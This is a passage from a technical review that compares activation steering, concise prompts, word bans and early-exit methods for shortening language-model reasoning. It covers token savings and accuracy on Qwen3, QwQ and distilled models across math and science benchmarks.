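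In one ablation, Hu and colleagues changed only the last stage, adding a fixed vector in the same layers, as ReflCtrl does, instead of removing part of the component. Traces became 27.8% longer. A direction that shortens reasoning under one update rule can therefore lengthen it under another. However, the effect of additive steering depends on the size of the added vector, and this ablation tested only one setting, so a different size might have shortened the traces.

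### CREST and ReflCtrl as rivals

Here are the tokens saved and the accuracy changes for all the models on which Hu and colleagues compared the methods. They ran CREST only on Qwen3-30B.

| Model and test | CREST | ReflCtrl | Reflection Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, MATH-500 | 8.0% longer, −0.3 | 13.9%, −1.0 | 21.8%, −0.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, GPQA Diamond | 3.4%, −3.4 | 17.7%, −1.5 | 21.0%, −1.5 |
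| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | – | 2.4% longer, 0.0 | 6.6%, −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | – | 2.3%, −1.5 | 9.6%, −1.5 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | – | 18.6%, −1.4 | 26.4%, −0.8 |
| QwQ-32B, GPQA Diamond | – | 7.0%, −2.1 | 15.8%, −2.1 |

CREST's developers saved at most 9% on any test with Qwen3-30B, so the method had already come close to failing on this model before the rerun. The rerun did worse than that on MATH-500. Its result looks like a failed replication when compared with the 34% that the developers saved, but they saved that much on a different model, the distilled 7B.

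ReflCtrl nearly matches its original saving on QwQ-32B, even though Hu and colleagues' default strength (λ = −0.48) is half the strength its developers used for their figure (λ = −0.96). On the other models, a stronger setting might have saved more but lowered accuracy somewhat. Reflection Steering's strength, by contrast, was chosen after seeing the results. The 21.8% and 13.9% figures therefore compare the methods at only one setting each, and their full curves could be closer together.

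Hu and colleagues checked their own result for overfitting. They had built the direction from the first 150 questions of MATH-500, so they scored the other 350 separately and found a saving of 23.4%, with accuracy up by 0.1 points. They then fixed the procedure before running it on 500 new problems. The saving was 21.0%, well above their 10% target. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and the lower confidence bound on the change was −1.69 points, which exceeded the one-point drop they had allowed.

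The QwQ-32B accuracies in these tests may be too low. The unmodified model scored 75.6% on MATH-500, while SEAL's developers measured 91.1% and FlowSteer's developers 90.8%. Trace lengths were almost the same in all three evaluations, so the model was probably reasoning normally and the grading may have missed some correct answers. The token savings should still be reliable.

### Poor transfer or poor tuning

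When other groups reran steering methods on the models they were built for, the reductions in reasoning length mostly held, but they were much smaller on Qwen3. The methods may not transfer, or their default settings may suit only the older models. The reruns also come from groups with competing methods, who have nothing to gain from tuning someone else's.

ReflCtrl and Reflection Steering both shortened reasoning least on Qwen3-8B, on both tests, although Hu and colleagues recalibrated Reflection Steering for each model and left ReflCtrl at its defaults. On each test, the order of the three models by savings was also the same for both methods. This is some evidence that the model itself matters, because poorly suited defaults alone should have weakened only ReflCtrl. Reflection markers may be harder to influence in Qwen3-8B, or less closely tied to length.

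But Qwen3 models do respond to steering. Vitenko tuned the strength of a steering vector separately for Qwen3 models of four sizes, from 1.7B to 235B parameters, and shortened reasoning by 30% to 35% on 400 MATH questions. The smallest model lost about 3 points of accuracy on MATH-500. In the same study, SEAL at its default settings shortened Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning by 16.4%. These results suggest that a poor result on Qwen3 at default settings is weak evidence of how well a method could work after tuning.

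A method's lead also tends to shrink when the method it is compared with is tuned. When the steering strengths of both FlowSteer and SEAL were tuned, FlowSteer used only 3% to 9% fewer tokens than SEAL, averaged over five tests. Its accuracy was 1.4 to 4.7 points higher, though on QwQ-32B most of that lead comes from five AIME questions in a single run.

None of these papers reruns Manifold Steering. Vitenko chose SEAL to represent that family of methods because it was the closest published alternative. Manifold Steering's reported savings of up to 71% therefore still rest on its developers' own tests.

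### Prompts in the rerun papers

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested a concise prompt. This is a serious gap for Qwen3-8B, where Reflection Steering saved 6.6% on MATH-500 and 9.6% on GPQA Diamond. In the CGRS paper, a concise prompt had saved 16% to 17% on the same model across four tests, including these two, without lowering accuracy.

*DoubtLess* includes a concise prompt, and FlowSteer's developers ran the Chain of Draft prompt. The comparison with a tuned SEAL, averaged over five tests, had a different result for each model.

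| Model | Chain of Draft | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 4% saved, +3.9 | 23% saved, +12.3 |
| Distilled 7B | 7% saved, −0.2 | 14% saved, +4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 9% saved, +2.8 | 7% saved, +1.0 |

SEAL was clearly better on the two small models. On QwQ-32B, the prompt saved slightly more tokens, and its whole lead in accuracy comes from three AIME questions. The small models' accuracy gains were again measured with greedy decoding, with a limit of 10,000 tokens on most tests.

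Zhuang and colleagues tried one prompt, "use less reflection", on the distilled 1.5B model. They describe reflection as a behavior that resists prompting, and the prompt removed fewer reflection keywords than SEAL. The average per response fell from 39.1 to 24.3 with the prompt and to 10.3 with SEAL. But the prompt shortened responses about as much, by 28% compared with SEAL's 29%. Accuracy was higher with SEAL, 73.4% compared with 67.2%, under a length limit that cut off many of the unmodified model's answers.

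## Steering, prompts, word bans and early exit on the same questions

Vitenko made the most direct comparison of steering with black-box methods, testing VERS, a new steering method, against a concise prompt, two word bans, SEAL and DEER on Qwen3-1.7B. The methods used the same decoding settings, and Vitenko fixed the steering strengths and the rules for passing before the test runs.

### A direction built from edited text

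Most steering vectors are differences between mean activations, but VERS edits a text description of the activations. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained on one layer of a language model. The verbalizer converts an activation from that layer into a few paragraphs describing it, and the reconstructor converts such a description back into an activation.

Vitenko trained a pair on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers and built the direction in four steps:

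1. Take one correct trace and find every paragraph break that comes just before "Wait", "But" or a similar word. The chosen trace has 35 of them.
2. Have the verbalizer describe the state at each break. The last paragraph of a description predicts what the model will write next, such as a question about a possible miscalculation.
3. Replace that last paragraph with a fixed one that predicts an ordinary next step, beginning with "Therefore".
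4. Have the reconstructor turn both versions into states, and subtract the original's state from the edited one's. Scale each of the 35 differences to length one, average them, and scale the average to length one.

Scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging gives every break the same weight. Suppose two breaks give the differences (3, 4) and (0, 20). Scaled, they are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), and their average has the direction (0.32, 0.95). Without scaling, the larger difference would dominate, and the direction would be (0.12, 0.99).

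During generation, VERS adds this one vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens. Full strength is α = 1. VERS does not use the autoencoder at this stage.

The chosen trace comes from the geometry problem in the first section, where a check beginning with "But" shows that an area of 624 is wrong. At least some of the checks used to derive the direction were therefore useful.

A single edit has roughly the effect its text describes. Vitenko applied one edit at one break, at a quarter of full strength, and let the model write 60 more tokens. At breaks just before a "Wait" paragraph, the model expressed doubt 96.5% of the time with no edit, 94.1% with a random vector and 74.2% with the edit toward continuing. At ordinary breaks, an edit toward doubt raised that rate from 8.8% to 35.1%.

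Averaging is less predictable. A direction averaged from doubt edits at the same 35 breaks added no measurable doubt over whole traces, but the VERS vector with its sign reversed, applied at quarter strength, nearly doubled the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt.

It's also unclear how much the descriptions contribute. The autoencoder recovers 63% of the variation in states from web and chat text, but only 30% in states from reasoning traces. One description includes a quotation that doesn't appear in the trace. Vitenko did not test whether the reconstructor would give an equally good direction from hand-written sentences, with no description of a real state. The direction does depend on the wording of the replacement paragraph. Five paraphrases gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.75, while the cosine stayed at 0.93 or above when the traces or the breaks changed.

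### Choosing the settings

Vitenko screened 16 combinations of strength and delay for VERS on 200 development questions, then ran the best four on 400. Using a rule fixed in advance, Vitenko chose the setting that used the fewest tokens among those with an estimated accuracy loss of at most 2 points. The same search was used for the difference-of-means direction described in the first section. For the prompt baseline, Vitenko tried only two wordings and kept the better one, "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations."

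VERS was therefore tuned more than the prompt. But nearly all the development questions came from GSM8K, and the strength chosen there was probably too high for harder mathematics. At that strength, VERS lost an estimated 0.4 points on the development questions and 3.05 on MATH-500.

### Steering against a seven-word prompt

Vitenko sampled every question four times with each method. The table gives tokens saved and the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

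| Questions | Unmodified accuracy | VERS | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, all 1,319 | 90.3% | 45.8%, −0.82 | 34.9%, −0.09 |
| GSM8K, 997 easy ones | 99.1% | 42.6%, −1.03 | 36.6%, −0.98 |
| GSM8K, 322 harder ones | 63.3% | 51.0%, −0.16 | 32.1%, +2.64 |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3%, −3.05 | 23.9%, −1.75 |

Over all of GSM8K, both methods are non-inferior at the 2-point limit, and VERS saves 11 points more. On the easy questions alone, VERS saves 6 points more with the same loss of accuracy. That advantage is small for a method that needs a specially trained pair of models.

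On the 322 harder questions, the prompt was 2.80 points more accurate than VERS, with an interval from 0.16 to 5.43, and it also beat the unmodified model. The prompt may have helped because fewer traces reached the token limit, but VERS shortened these traces far more without improving accuracy. If finishing earlier helped both methods, steering must have cancelled that gain by causing other errors. The questions were not entirely held out, since 86 of them were also among the development questions.

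Neither the prompt nor VERS passes the non-inferiority test on MATH-500. The model gets about 44 of the 500 answers wrong unmodified, 53 with the prompt and 60 with VERS. Nearly three quarters of VERS's accuracy loss comes from the 134 problems at the highest difficulty level, where accuracy fell by 8.2 points.

A comparison at equal accuracy might look better for steering. VERS at half strength saved 29.8% and lost 1.62 points of accuracy on 400 other MATH questions with the same mix of difficulty levels. Full-strength VERS gave almost the same result on those questions as on MATH-500, so the two sets seem similar enough for a rough comparison. Half-strength steering would then save about 6 percentage points more than the prompt for about the same loss of accuracy. Vitenko did not run half-strength steering and the prompt on the same questions, which would be the most useful addition to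 the study.

### Random vectors and an ordinary steering vector

Random vectors, added with the same strength at the same breaks, made MATH-500 traces 5% to 8% longer, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On the easy GSM8K questions, they left the length unchanged or increased it by up to 19%. The shortening therefore depends on the steering vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

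The difference-of-means direction is the more interesting control because most other methods build their vectors this way. Tuned by the same procedure as VERS, it saved 26.8% of tokens on the easy GSM8K questions and 20.1% on MATH-500, compared with 37.0% and 23.9% for the seven-word prompt in the same test. It lost about 0.3 points less accuracy than the prompt on each.

The amount of doubt a method removed did not determine how much it shortened the reasoning. On MATH-500, the ordinary vector removed 77% of the paragraphs with an English doubt word and the prompt removed only 29%, yet the prompt saved more tokens. In an earlier test on 150 questions, Vitenko ran VERS and the ordinary vector at strengths that each removed about 90% of those paragraphs. VERS shortened the median reasoning by 55% and the ordinary vector by 27%. The VERS direction therefore changes more than the checks that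 a keyword count can find.

Steering could also shorten traces by damaging the model, if distortions build up as Yan and colleagues had warned. Vitenko tested for this by running 789 finished VERS answers through the model with and without steering. Outside the steered paragraph breaks, 99.1% of the token probabilities changed by less than 20%. The suppression stayed just as strong up to the 50th paragraph. Steering only at paragraph breaks, which are 3% to 5% of the tokens, apparently avoids the buildup.

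The traces remained about as readable. A model acting as a blind judge accepted 83.5% of the correct VERS traces as worked examples for a student, compared with 85.0% of the unmodified ones.

### Word bans, SEAL and DEER

Vitenko used those 400 MATH questions for the comparison with published methods. The matched ban blocks eight words, such as "Wait", "But" and "Maybe", only at the start of a paragraph and after 256 tokens, the same points where VERS acts. The global ban blocks them everywhere. Vitenko tested SEAL at its default strength, at a strength tuned on the development questions, and at half strength with its vector applied on VERS's schedule.

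| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 | −4.75 to −1.31 |
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 | −4.62 to −1.69 |
| Global ban | 30.5% | −5.06 | −7.00 to −3.25 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 | −3.00 to −0.31 |
| Matched ban | 24.8% | −2.62 | −4.00 to −1.31 |
| SEAL vector, VERS's schedule | 19.5% | −2.25 | −3.69 to −0.94 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 | −3.38 to −0.25 |
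| SEAL, default | 16.4% | −1.06 | −2.38 to +0.25 |

No method meets the non-inferiority criterion against the unmodified model, because every interval for the accuracy difference extends below −2 points. Vitenko also set a rule in advance for comparing the methods with each other. One method passes against another if the interval for the difference in tokens saved is entirely above zero in its favor and the interval for its accuracy minus the other's does not extend below −2 points. A method can therefore pass even if it is slightly less accurate than the other.

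| Comparison | Extra tokens saved, in points | Accuracy difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-strength VERS against matched ban | 5.0 (1.7 to 8.4) | +1.00 (−0.38 to +2.38) | Passes |
| Half-strength VERS against tuned SEAL | 11.1 (7.4 to 14.9) | +0.12 (−1.31 to +1.62) | Passes |
| Half-strength VERS against SEAL vector, VERS's schedule | 10.3 (7.0 to 13.9) | +0.62 (−0.81 to +2.06) | Passes |
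| Half-strength VERS against default SEAL | 13.4 (10.4 to 16.4) | −0.56 (−2.06 to +0.88) | Fails |
| Full-strength VERS against matched ban | 7.4 (3.5 to 11.5) | −0.50 (−2.01 to +0.94) | Fails |
| DEER against full-strength VERS | 5.4 (0.8 to 10.3) | +0.19 (−1.62 to +1.88) | Passes |
| DEER against half-strength VERS | 7.9 (3.2 to 12.5) | −1.31 (−2.94 to +0.31) | Fails |

Two of the failed comparisons missed the threshold by a few hundredths of a point, so the pass/fail labels matter less than the intervals. Vitenko did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction for seven would widen them by a factor of about 1.4. By that rough calculation, half-strength VERS would still pass its three tests, though only narrowly against the matched ban, and DEER would no longer pass against full-strength VERS.

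SEAL's own tests didn't settle whether steering at paragraph breaks is just another way of blocking "Wait". The best available evidence is the comparison with the matched ban. Half-strength VERS saved more than the ban at the same positions and was probably no less accurate, so the vector must affect more than the opening word. Still, the ban achieved 83% of the saving without any knowledge of the model's internals.

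SEAL does not have the same clear advantage over the ban. Tuned SEAL saved 6 points less than the matched ban but also lost 0.9 points less accuracy. Applying SEAL's vector on VERS's schedule hardly changed its savings, so most of VERS's lead over SEAL must come from the difference in their vectors.

Early exit is harder to beat. DEER saved the most tokens, even counting its discarded trial answers, and was about as accurate as full-strength VERS. Half-strength VERS saved 8 percentage points less than DEER but may be 1.3 points more accurate. Vitenko had decided in advance to settle such trade-offs by counting the tokens used per accepted answer when a method gets two tries and the unmodified model gets two more if both answers are wrong. DEER needed 9,083 tokens, half-strength VERS 9,688, default SEAL 11,084 and the unmodified model 13,084. This tie-break suits work where someone can check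 the answers, such as generating training data. A user who gets only one answer and can't check it would give more weight to the lost accuracy.

### Stopping early or steering the rest

Another of Vitenko's experiments tests how useful reasoning is after the answer has settled. On 387 development questions, the model reasoned until four trial answers in a row agreed, typically after about 540 tokens. It then continued from the same text in different ways.

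| Continuation | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the settled answer | 39.5% | 0 |
| End the reasoning and write an answer | 49.4% | 0 |
| Reason normally | 53.2% | 2,388 |
| Reason with VERS | 53.0% | 588 |
| Reason with the difference-of-means direction | 54.5% | 1,468 |

An answer that has stopped changing can still be wrong, and on these questions further reasoning often corrected it. VERS removed three quarters of that further reasoning, with an estimated change in score of −0.3 points (interval −3.2 to +2.7). This is the study's strongest result for steering, because the comparison holds everything before the intervention constant.

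However, Vitenko had chosen VERS's settings on almost the same 400 questions. The stopping rule is also cruder than DEER's confidence threshold. On the 400 MATH questions, DEER's rule reduced accuracy no more than full-strength steering did.

### Larger Qwen3 models

Larger models have more numbers in their residual streams, so the vector from Qwen3-1.7B does not fit them directly. Vitenko ran the same text through the small model and a larger one, recorded about 46,700 pairs of states at matching tokens, and fitted a linear map from one to the other:

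h(large) ≈ W h(small) + b

The VERS direction is a difference between two states, so the constant b cancels. Multiplying the direction by W and scaling the result to length one gives a direction for the larger model. The table shows the results of a separate run on the same 400 MATH questions.

| Model | Strength α | Unmodified accuracy | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.00 | 90.2% | 30.2% | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.4) |
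| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 97.8% | 31.9% | −0.1 (−0.9 to +0.6) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.75 | 99.0% | 30.2% | −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.50 | 99.2% | 35.1% | −0.8 (−1.4 to −0.2) |

The savings are similar partly because of the tuning. Among the strengths that lowered accuracy by at most 1 point on the development questions, Vitenko chose the one whose saving was closest to the smallest model's. The accuracy changes are more informative, but they are small partly because these questions are easy for the larger models. Even so, a drop from 99.2% to 98.4% doubles the number of wrong answers. On competition problems, every model's accuracy fell by between 3 and 7 points.

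Random directions sent through the same maps lengthened the traces by 4% to 7%, so the mapping itself doesn't explain the savings. A difference-of-means direction built from the larger model's own states saved 26.7% on Qwen3-8B and 25.9% on Qwen3-30B, about 5 percentage points less than VERS on each. It needs no autoencoder or map, so it would be more practical for many users.

On the smallest model, full-strength VERS scored 2.1 points below the unmodified model in this run and 3.1 points below it in the other. VERS's own accuracy was nearly the same in both runs (88.1% and 88.3%), so the difference comes from the unmodified model's score.

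Vitenko did not give the larger models the concise prompt, so it is unknown whether VERS keeps its lead over prompting as models grow.

All these numbers come from one author's code, and outside researchers have not rerun them as they have SEAL's. The study reports results unfavorable to its own method, VERS, so bias toward it is less of a worry than usual. The choice of models and questions is a greater limitation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, word bans reduced accuracy far more in small Qwen3 models than in QwQ-32B, so a ban may look worse here than it would on other models. DEER's trial answers add more overhead in programming, where the same ranking might not hold. The evidence supports a ranking of these methods only for Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics. For the larger models, it supports only the claim that the direction still shortens traces.

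### Other tests with a prompt

The clearest result in favor of steering comes from Zhuang and colleagues, who filtered the SEAL vector to use only places where the model reliably reflects. With this vector and a second correction that removes traces of the question's content, the distilled 1.5B model scored 78.4% on MATH-500, against 67.2% with the prompt "use less reflection" and 60.8% unmodified. Steering reduced the number of words by 35%, and the prompt reduced it by 28%. The tight token limit helped both methods, but Zhuang and colleagues chose the vector's strength, layer and filter, and tuned the prompt far less.

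They also turned the prompt into a vector by subtracting the model's state without the instruction from its state with it. The instruction had worked as text, but steering with this vector changed almost nothing. Accuracy was 61.0%, and responses were 4% longer.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, had more success with the same idea. They asked the distilled 7B model and Qwen3-4B-Thinking to solve 200 GSM8K problems with either detailed or concise reasoning, and took the average difference between the models' states under the two prompts. Adding this direction made responses longer and subtracting it made them shorter, most reliably in layers 8 to 15 of the 7B model's 28. Zhuang and colleagues had steered their 28-layer model at layer 20, which may be why their prompt vector failed.

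Du and colleagues then added "Be concise" to the prompt and measured the model's internal states just before each "Wait". The states moved along the direction toward concise reasoning. In later layers, words such as "but" became less likely relative to words such as "so", and in the last layers "Wait" became less likely. Steering had the same effects. A good prompt and a steering vector may act on the same internal signal, which could explain why they often shorten reasoning by similar amounts.

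The overlap is not very surprising, because the steering direction came from prompts that asked for concision. It may not extend to vectors built from expressions of doubt. In Vitenko's MATH-500 test, VERS removed 89% of the doubting paragraphs and the prompt removed 29%, which suggests that they don't simply do the same thing at different strengths.

Two further studies compare prompting with steering as ways to increase reflection, and they reach opposite results. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models without reasoning training a word problem and a solution containing a deliberate mistake, followed by a single word. Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 3.7% of the time when that word was "Answer" and 36.0% when it was "Wait". Gemma3-4B answered correctly 15.7% and 58.7% of the time. The researchers computed vectors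 from such contrasts and added them at the position of the last word. Steering toward reflection raised accuracy, but never as much as an explicit written cue did. Steering away from reflection had a larger effect.

By contrast, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, found steering more effective than instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of at most 50 directions from a learned set of 65,536. For each of five reasoning strategies, including backtracking, they picked the direction that best induced it on 50 validation responses. Three language models then voted on whether the next 512 steered tokens showed the strategy more clearly than an unsteered continuation did. The table gives the success rate averaged over the five strategies and two models, distilled Llama-8B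 and Qwen3-8B.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of strategy keywords | 41% | 49% |
| An instruction inserted into the trace | 43% | 51% |
| Difference-of-means vector | 62% | 72% |
| Sparse autoencoder direction | 76% | 87% |

The gap was widest for backtracking. On Qwen3-8B, the inserted instruction induced backtracking in 12% of the AIME responses, while the ordinary vector induced it in 55%.

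The results probably conflict because the experiments were set up differently. Chang and colleagues changed the activations at a single token and compared this with a cue placed exactly where the model had to continue. Fang and colleagues steered every token of the continuation and compared this with an instruction inside a trace thousands of tokens long, where reasoning models often ignore instructions.

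Fang and colleagues also steered the last layer, after which the model only converts the state into token scores. Their intervention is therefore close to a fixed adjustment to the scores of the whole vocabulary. It worked much better than raising the scores of a short list of keywords, but more extensive score changes might achieve much of the same effect without access to the activations.

Neither study measured how well a prompt shortens reasoning. In a preliminary test, Fang and colleagues subtracted their directions instead of adding them, which made the targeted strategies 30% less frequent and the reasoning 14% shorter.

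## Whether internal signals can tell useful checks from wasted ones

Prompting for brevity and penalizing the word "Wait" both shorten reasoning everywhere, without distinguishing checks that catch mistakes from checks that repeat finished calculations. A signal from inside the model might make it possible to remove only the repeated calculations. This is the strongest argument for using internal signals, because better wording or a better-tuned penalty cannot do the same.

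Vitenko measured how often checks affect the model's answer. In 1,000 traces on MATH training questions, Qwen3-1.7B expressed doubt and began a check 43,539 times. Vitenko forced the model to answer just before each check and again when the check ended, at most four paragraphs later.

| Forced answer before and after the check | Share of checks |
|---|---|
| Wrong, stays wrong | 55.6% |
| Right, stays right | 41.4% |
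| Wrong, becomes right | 1.8% |
| Right, becomes wrong | 1.2% |

By these counts, a check corrects about 3% of the wrong answers it follows and changes about 3% of the right ones to wrong. Both rates are low, but a trace contains more than 40 checks on average. The labels are also rough, because a check that fails to correct a wrong answer may still rule out a bad approach and lead to the solution later.

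The possible gain is larger on other models. Jayabahu and Adeleke found that late reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B changed a right answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong answer on 5.1%. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%.

### Reading activations to decide when to stop

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal signal that an answer is already correct. They split reasoning traces into chunks at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find and grade the intermediate answer in each chunk. They then trained a probe to predict the grade from the last layer's state at the end of the chunk. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

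The usual measure of such a probe is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the distilled Llama-8B on MATH, the AUC was 0.84. The scores were also well calibrated there, so answers with a score near 0.85 were right about 85% of the time. The average gap between the score and the share of correct answers was 0.03.

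To save tokens, Zhang and colleagues ended each trace at the first intermediate answer whose probe score passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, Llama-8B used 24% fewer tokens and reached 88.2% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for full traces. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. They compared the probe only with a rule that stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. At about the same token count, accuracy was roughly 82.5% with that rule and 87.4% with the probe.

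The probe reads activations without steering them, so the model's output is unchanged up to the stopping point. The probe can cut off everything after a correct answer, but it cannot remove a wasted check from the middle of a trace and let the useful work continue.

It's also unclear that reading hidden states is better than asking for a trial answer. In Azizi and colleagues' tests, DEER, which uses only token probabilities, saved 20% on MATH-500 with the same model and no loss of accuracy. The probe saved 19%. The settings differed, and the probe has the advantage of needing no trial answers, but the result gives no sign that hidden states hold much extra information about when to stop.

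Calibration was worse on harder problems. A probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.76 on AIME, but the gap between its scores and the actual share of correct answers grew to 0.28. Only about a third of Llama-8B's intermediate answers on AIME were correct, compared with three quarters on MATH, so the probe was probably overconfident. A threshold that is safe on MATH could stop many AIME traces at a wrong answer.

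### Accuracy losses on competition problems

A method most needs to keep useful checks on hard problems. Vitenko tested VERS on 128 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023 and the HMMT contest of February 2025, with eight samples per problem.

| Model | Unmodified accuracy | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | 11.1% | −3.2 |
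| Qwen3-30B | 76.6% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.4% | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The same vector shortened reasoning by 30% to 35% on ordinary MATH questions. On competition problems it shortens reasoning less and reduces accuracy more, and larger models do not reliably lose less accuracy. The 8B model clearly lost less than the smallest one, but the uncertainty intervals for the two largest are too wide to tell whether they did too. The 235B model's accuracy fell by 5.6 points, which increased its wrong answers by a third.

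The same pattern appears within MATH-500. From the easiest level to the hardest, VERS changed the 1.7B model's accuracy by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points. The hardest level also had the smallest saving, 24.8%.

Other methods lost accuracy on the competition problems too. The table gives tokens saved and the accuracy change, with an asterisk where the 95% interval for the change includes zero.

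| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, main strength | 14.1%, −7.0 | 11.1%, −3.2 |
| VERS, half strength | 11.7%, −5.6 | – |
| Difference-of-means vector | 9.3%, −5.7 | 8.8%, −2.4* |
| Word ban at the same positions | 12.6%, −6.5 | 13.1%, −2.6 |
| SEAL, default | 3.7%, −4.3 | 6.3%, −2.1* |
| DEER | 7.6%, −2.2* | 8.5%, −2.7 |

None of these methods met the 2-point non-inferiority limit. On the 8B model, the word ban shortened reasoning slightly more than VERS and lost slightly less accuracy, so the internal direction had no visible advantage here over blocking eight words. Vitenko did not test the concise prompt on these problems.

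The simplest explanation is that hard problems need more of their checks. But steering may also do other damage. At full strength, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers, and the 235B model hit the token limit in 39% of its answers when Vitenko raised the strength from 1.5 to 2. Vitenko's tests do not separate the effect of removing checks from this other damage. DEER does not change activations and still lost accuracy on the 8B model, which suggests that missing reasoning causes at least part of the loss.

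### Two attempts to spare the useful checks

Vitenko then tried to make VERS selective. Here, a check counts as useful if it changes a wrong forced answer to a right one, and as redundant if it leaves a right answer unchanged.

The model's state contains information about whether a check will be useful. A linear probe on the state just before a check separates useful checks from redundant ones with an AUC of 0.75. A second probe, applied to the state at every paragraph break, predicts with an AUC of 0.84 whether a useful check is about to start.

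The first design rebuilt the steering vector from redundant checks only, so that it would not suppress useful ones. The new vector was almost identical to one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99. On 400 hard MATH questions, it shortened reasoning by 30.2% and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 29.5% and 3.3 points for the original vector.

A toy case with two numbers shows how a probe can succeed where the vector fails. Suppose ordinary states average (0, 0), states before useful checks average (10, 1), and states before redundant checks average (10, −1). A probe can use the second number to tell the two kinds of check apart. But the directions from ordinary states to each kind are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. The shared component is much larger than the difference, so a vector that suppresses one kind of check also suppresses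 the other. Vitenko's descriptions of the model's states suggest that the shared component is a tendency to start doubting once the model has an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

The second design kept the original vector and used the second probe as a gate. When the probe predicted a useful check, the software skipped steering at that paragraph break and the next three. Skipping steering at any breaks should protect some accuracy, so Vitenko compared the gate with random skipping that left the same share of breaks unsteered, about 28%. The two versions therefore differed only in where they skipped steering.

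On another 400 hard MATH questions, the gate scored 86.75% and random skipping 87.75%. This difference in accuracy could be chance (the interval runs from −2.7 to +0.6 points). The gate cut tokens by 20.1% and random skipping by 29.5%, a difference that could not be chance. Vitenko also counted the checks that remained in 200 sampled traces from each version.

| Steering | Useful checks per trace | Redundant checks per trace |
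|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| At every break | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| Gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The gate kept twice as many useful checks as random skipping did, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. It often fired at the start of a series of doubts, and the whole series then continued.

### Why a readable signal gave so little control

Useful checks are so rare that even a good probe mostly raises false alarms. Only about 5 of every 1,000 paragraph breaks come just before one. The gate switches steering off at the 100 breaks with the highest probe scores, which catches about 37% of the useful checks, or roughly two of the five. No useful check follows the other 98 breaks.

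Zhang and colleagues' probe had the same AUC on MATH, 0.84, and worked well as a stopping rule. But it detected correct answers, which made up about 77% of its cases, while Vitenko's gate had to detect an event that occurs 0.5% of the time. AUC does not depend on how common the target is, so a detector with the same AUC can be much less useful when its target is rare.

The rarity of useful checks explains the lost savings but not why accuracy did not rise. The gate preserved an extra 0.24 useful checks per trace, which would have raised accuracy by many points if each had decided the final answer. Most checks that repair a forced answer therefore do not decide the final one. The model either would have found the right answer without them or loses it again later. A better probe for the same label might not help much, because the label would have to identify checks that the final answer depends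 on.

Steering also changes the states that the probe reads. Vitenko trained the probe on unmodified traces and set it to fire at 10% of breaks, but it fired at 12.1% once steering was on.

Even a direction that is easy to read may have no effect when someone pushes on it. Jayabahu and Adeleke built one from a guessing game that separated its two classes with an AUC of 0.78, yet adding it hardly changed the length of mathematical reasoning. Their halt vector had a slightly lower AUC on its own task, 0.76, and controlled length strongly. (Trained into the weights, it also cuts more where a problem has more removable reasoning, with a correlation of 0.70.)

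Vitenko tested only two designs and says the results do not rule out selective control. Two methods from 2026 make the intervention depend on the model's state in other ways.

### FlowSteer: a different shift for each state

A fixed vector moves every state by the same amount. Suppose two verbose states are (0, 0) and (0, 4), and two concise states are (2, 1) and (2, 3). The averages differ by (2, 0), so ordinary steering adds (2, 0) to each verbose state, giving (2, 0) and (2, 4). Their average now matches that of the concise states, but they are too far apart. FlowSteer, the method in *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, can learn to shift the first by (2, 1) and the second by (2, −1), which moves both onto concise states.

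It learns this with flow matching, a technique from image generation. Training pairs a verbose state x₀ with a nearby concise state x₁ and picks a point on the line between them,

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

with t between 0 and 1. A small network sees xₜ and t, and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. During generation, the software starts from the current state and follows the predicted velocities from t = 0 to t = 1. An extra term pushes along states that would otherwise barely move. On average, the steered states ended up 5.4 times closer to the concise ones than with SEAL's vector, by the distance measures the developers used.

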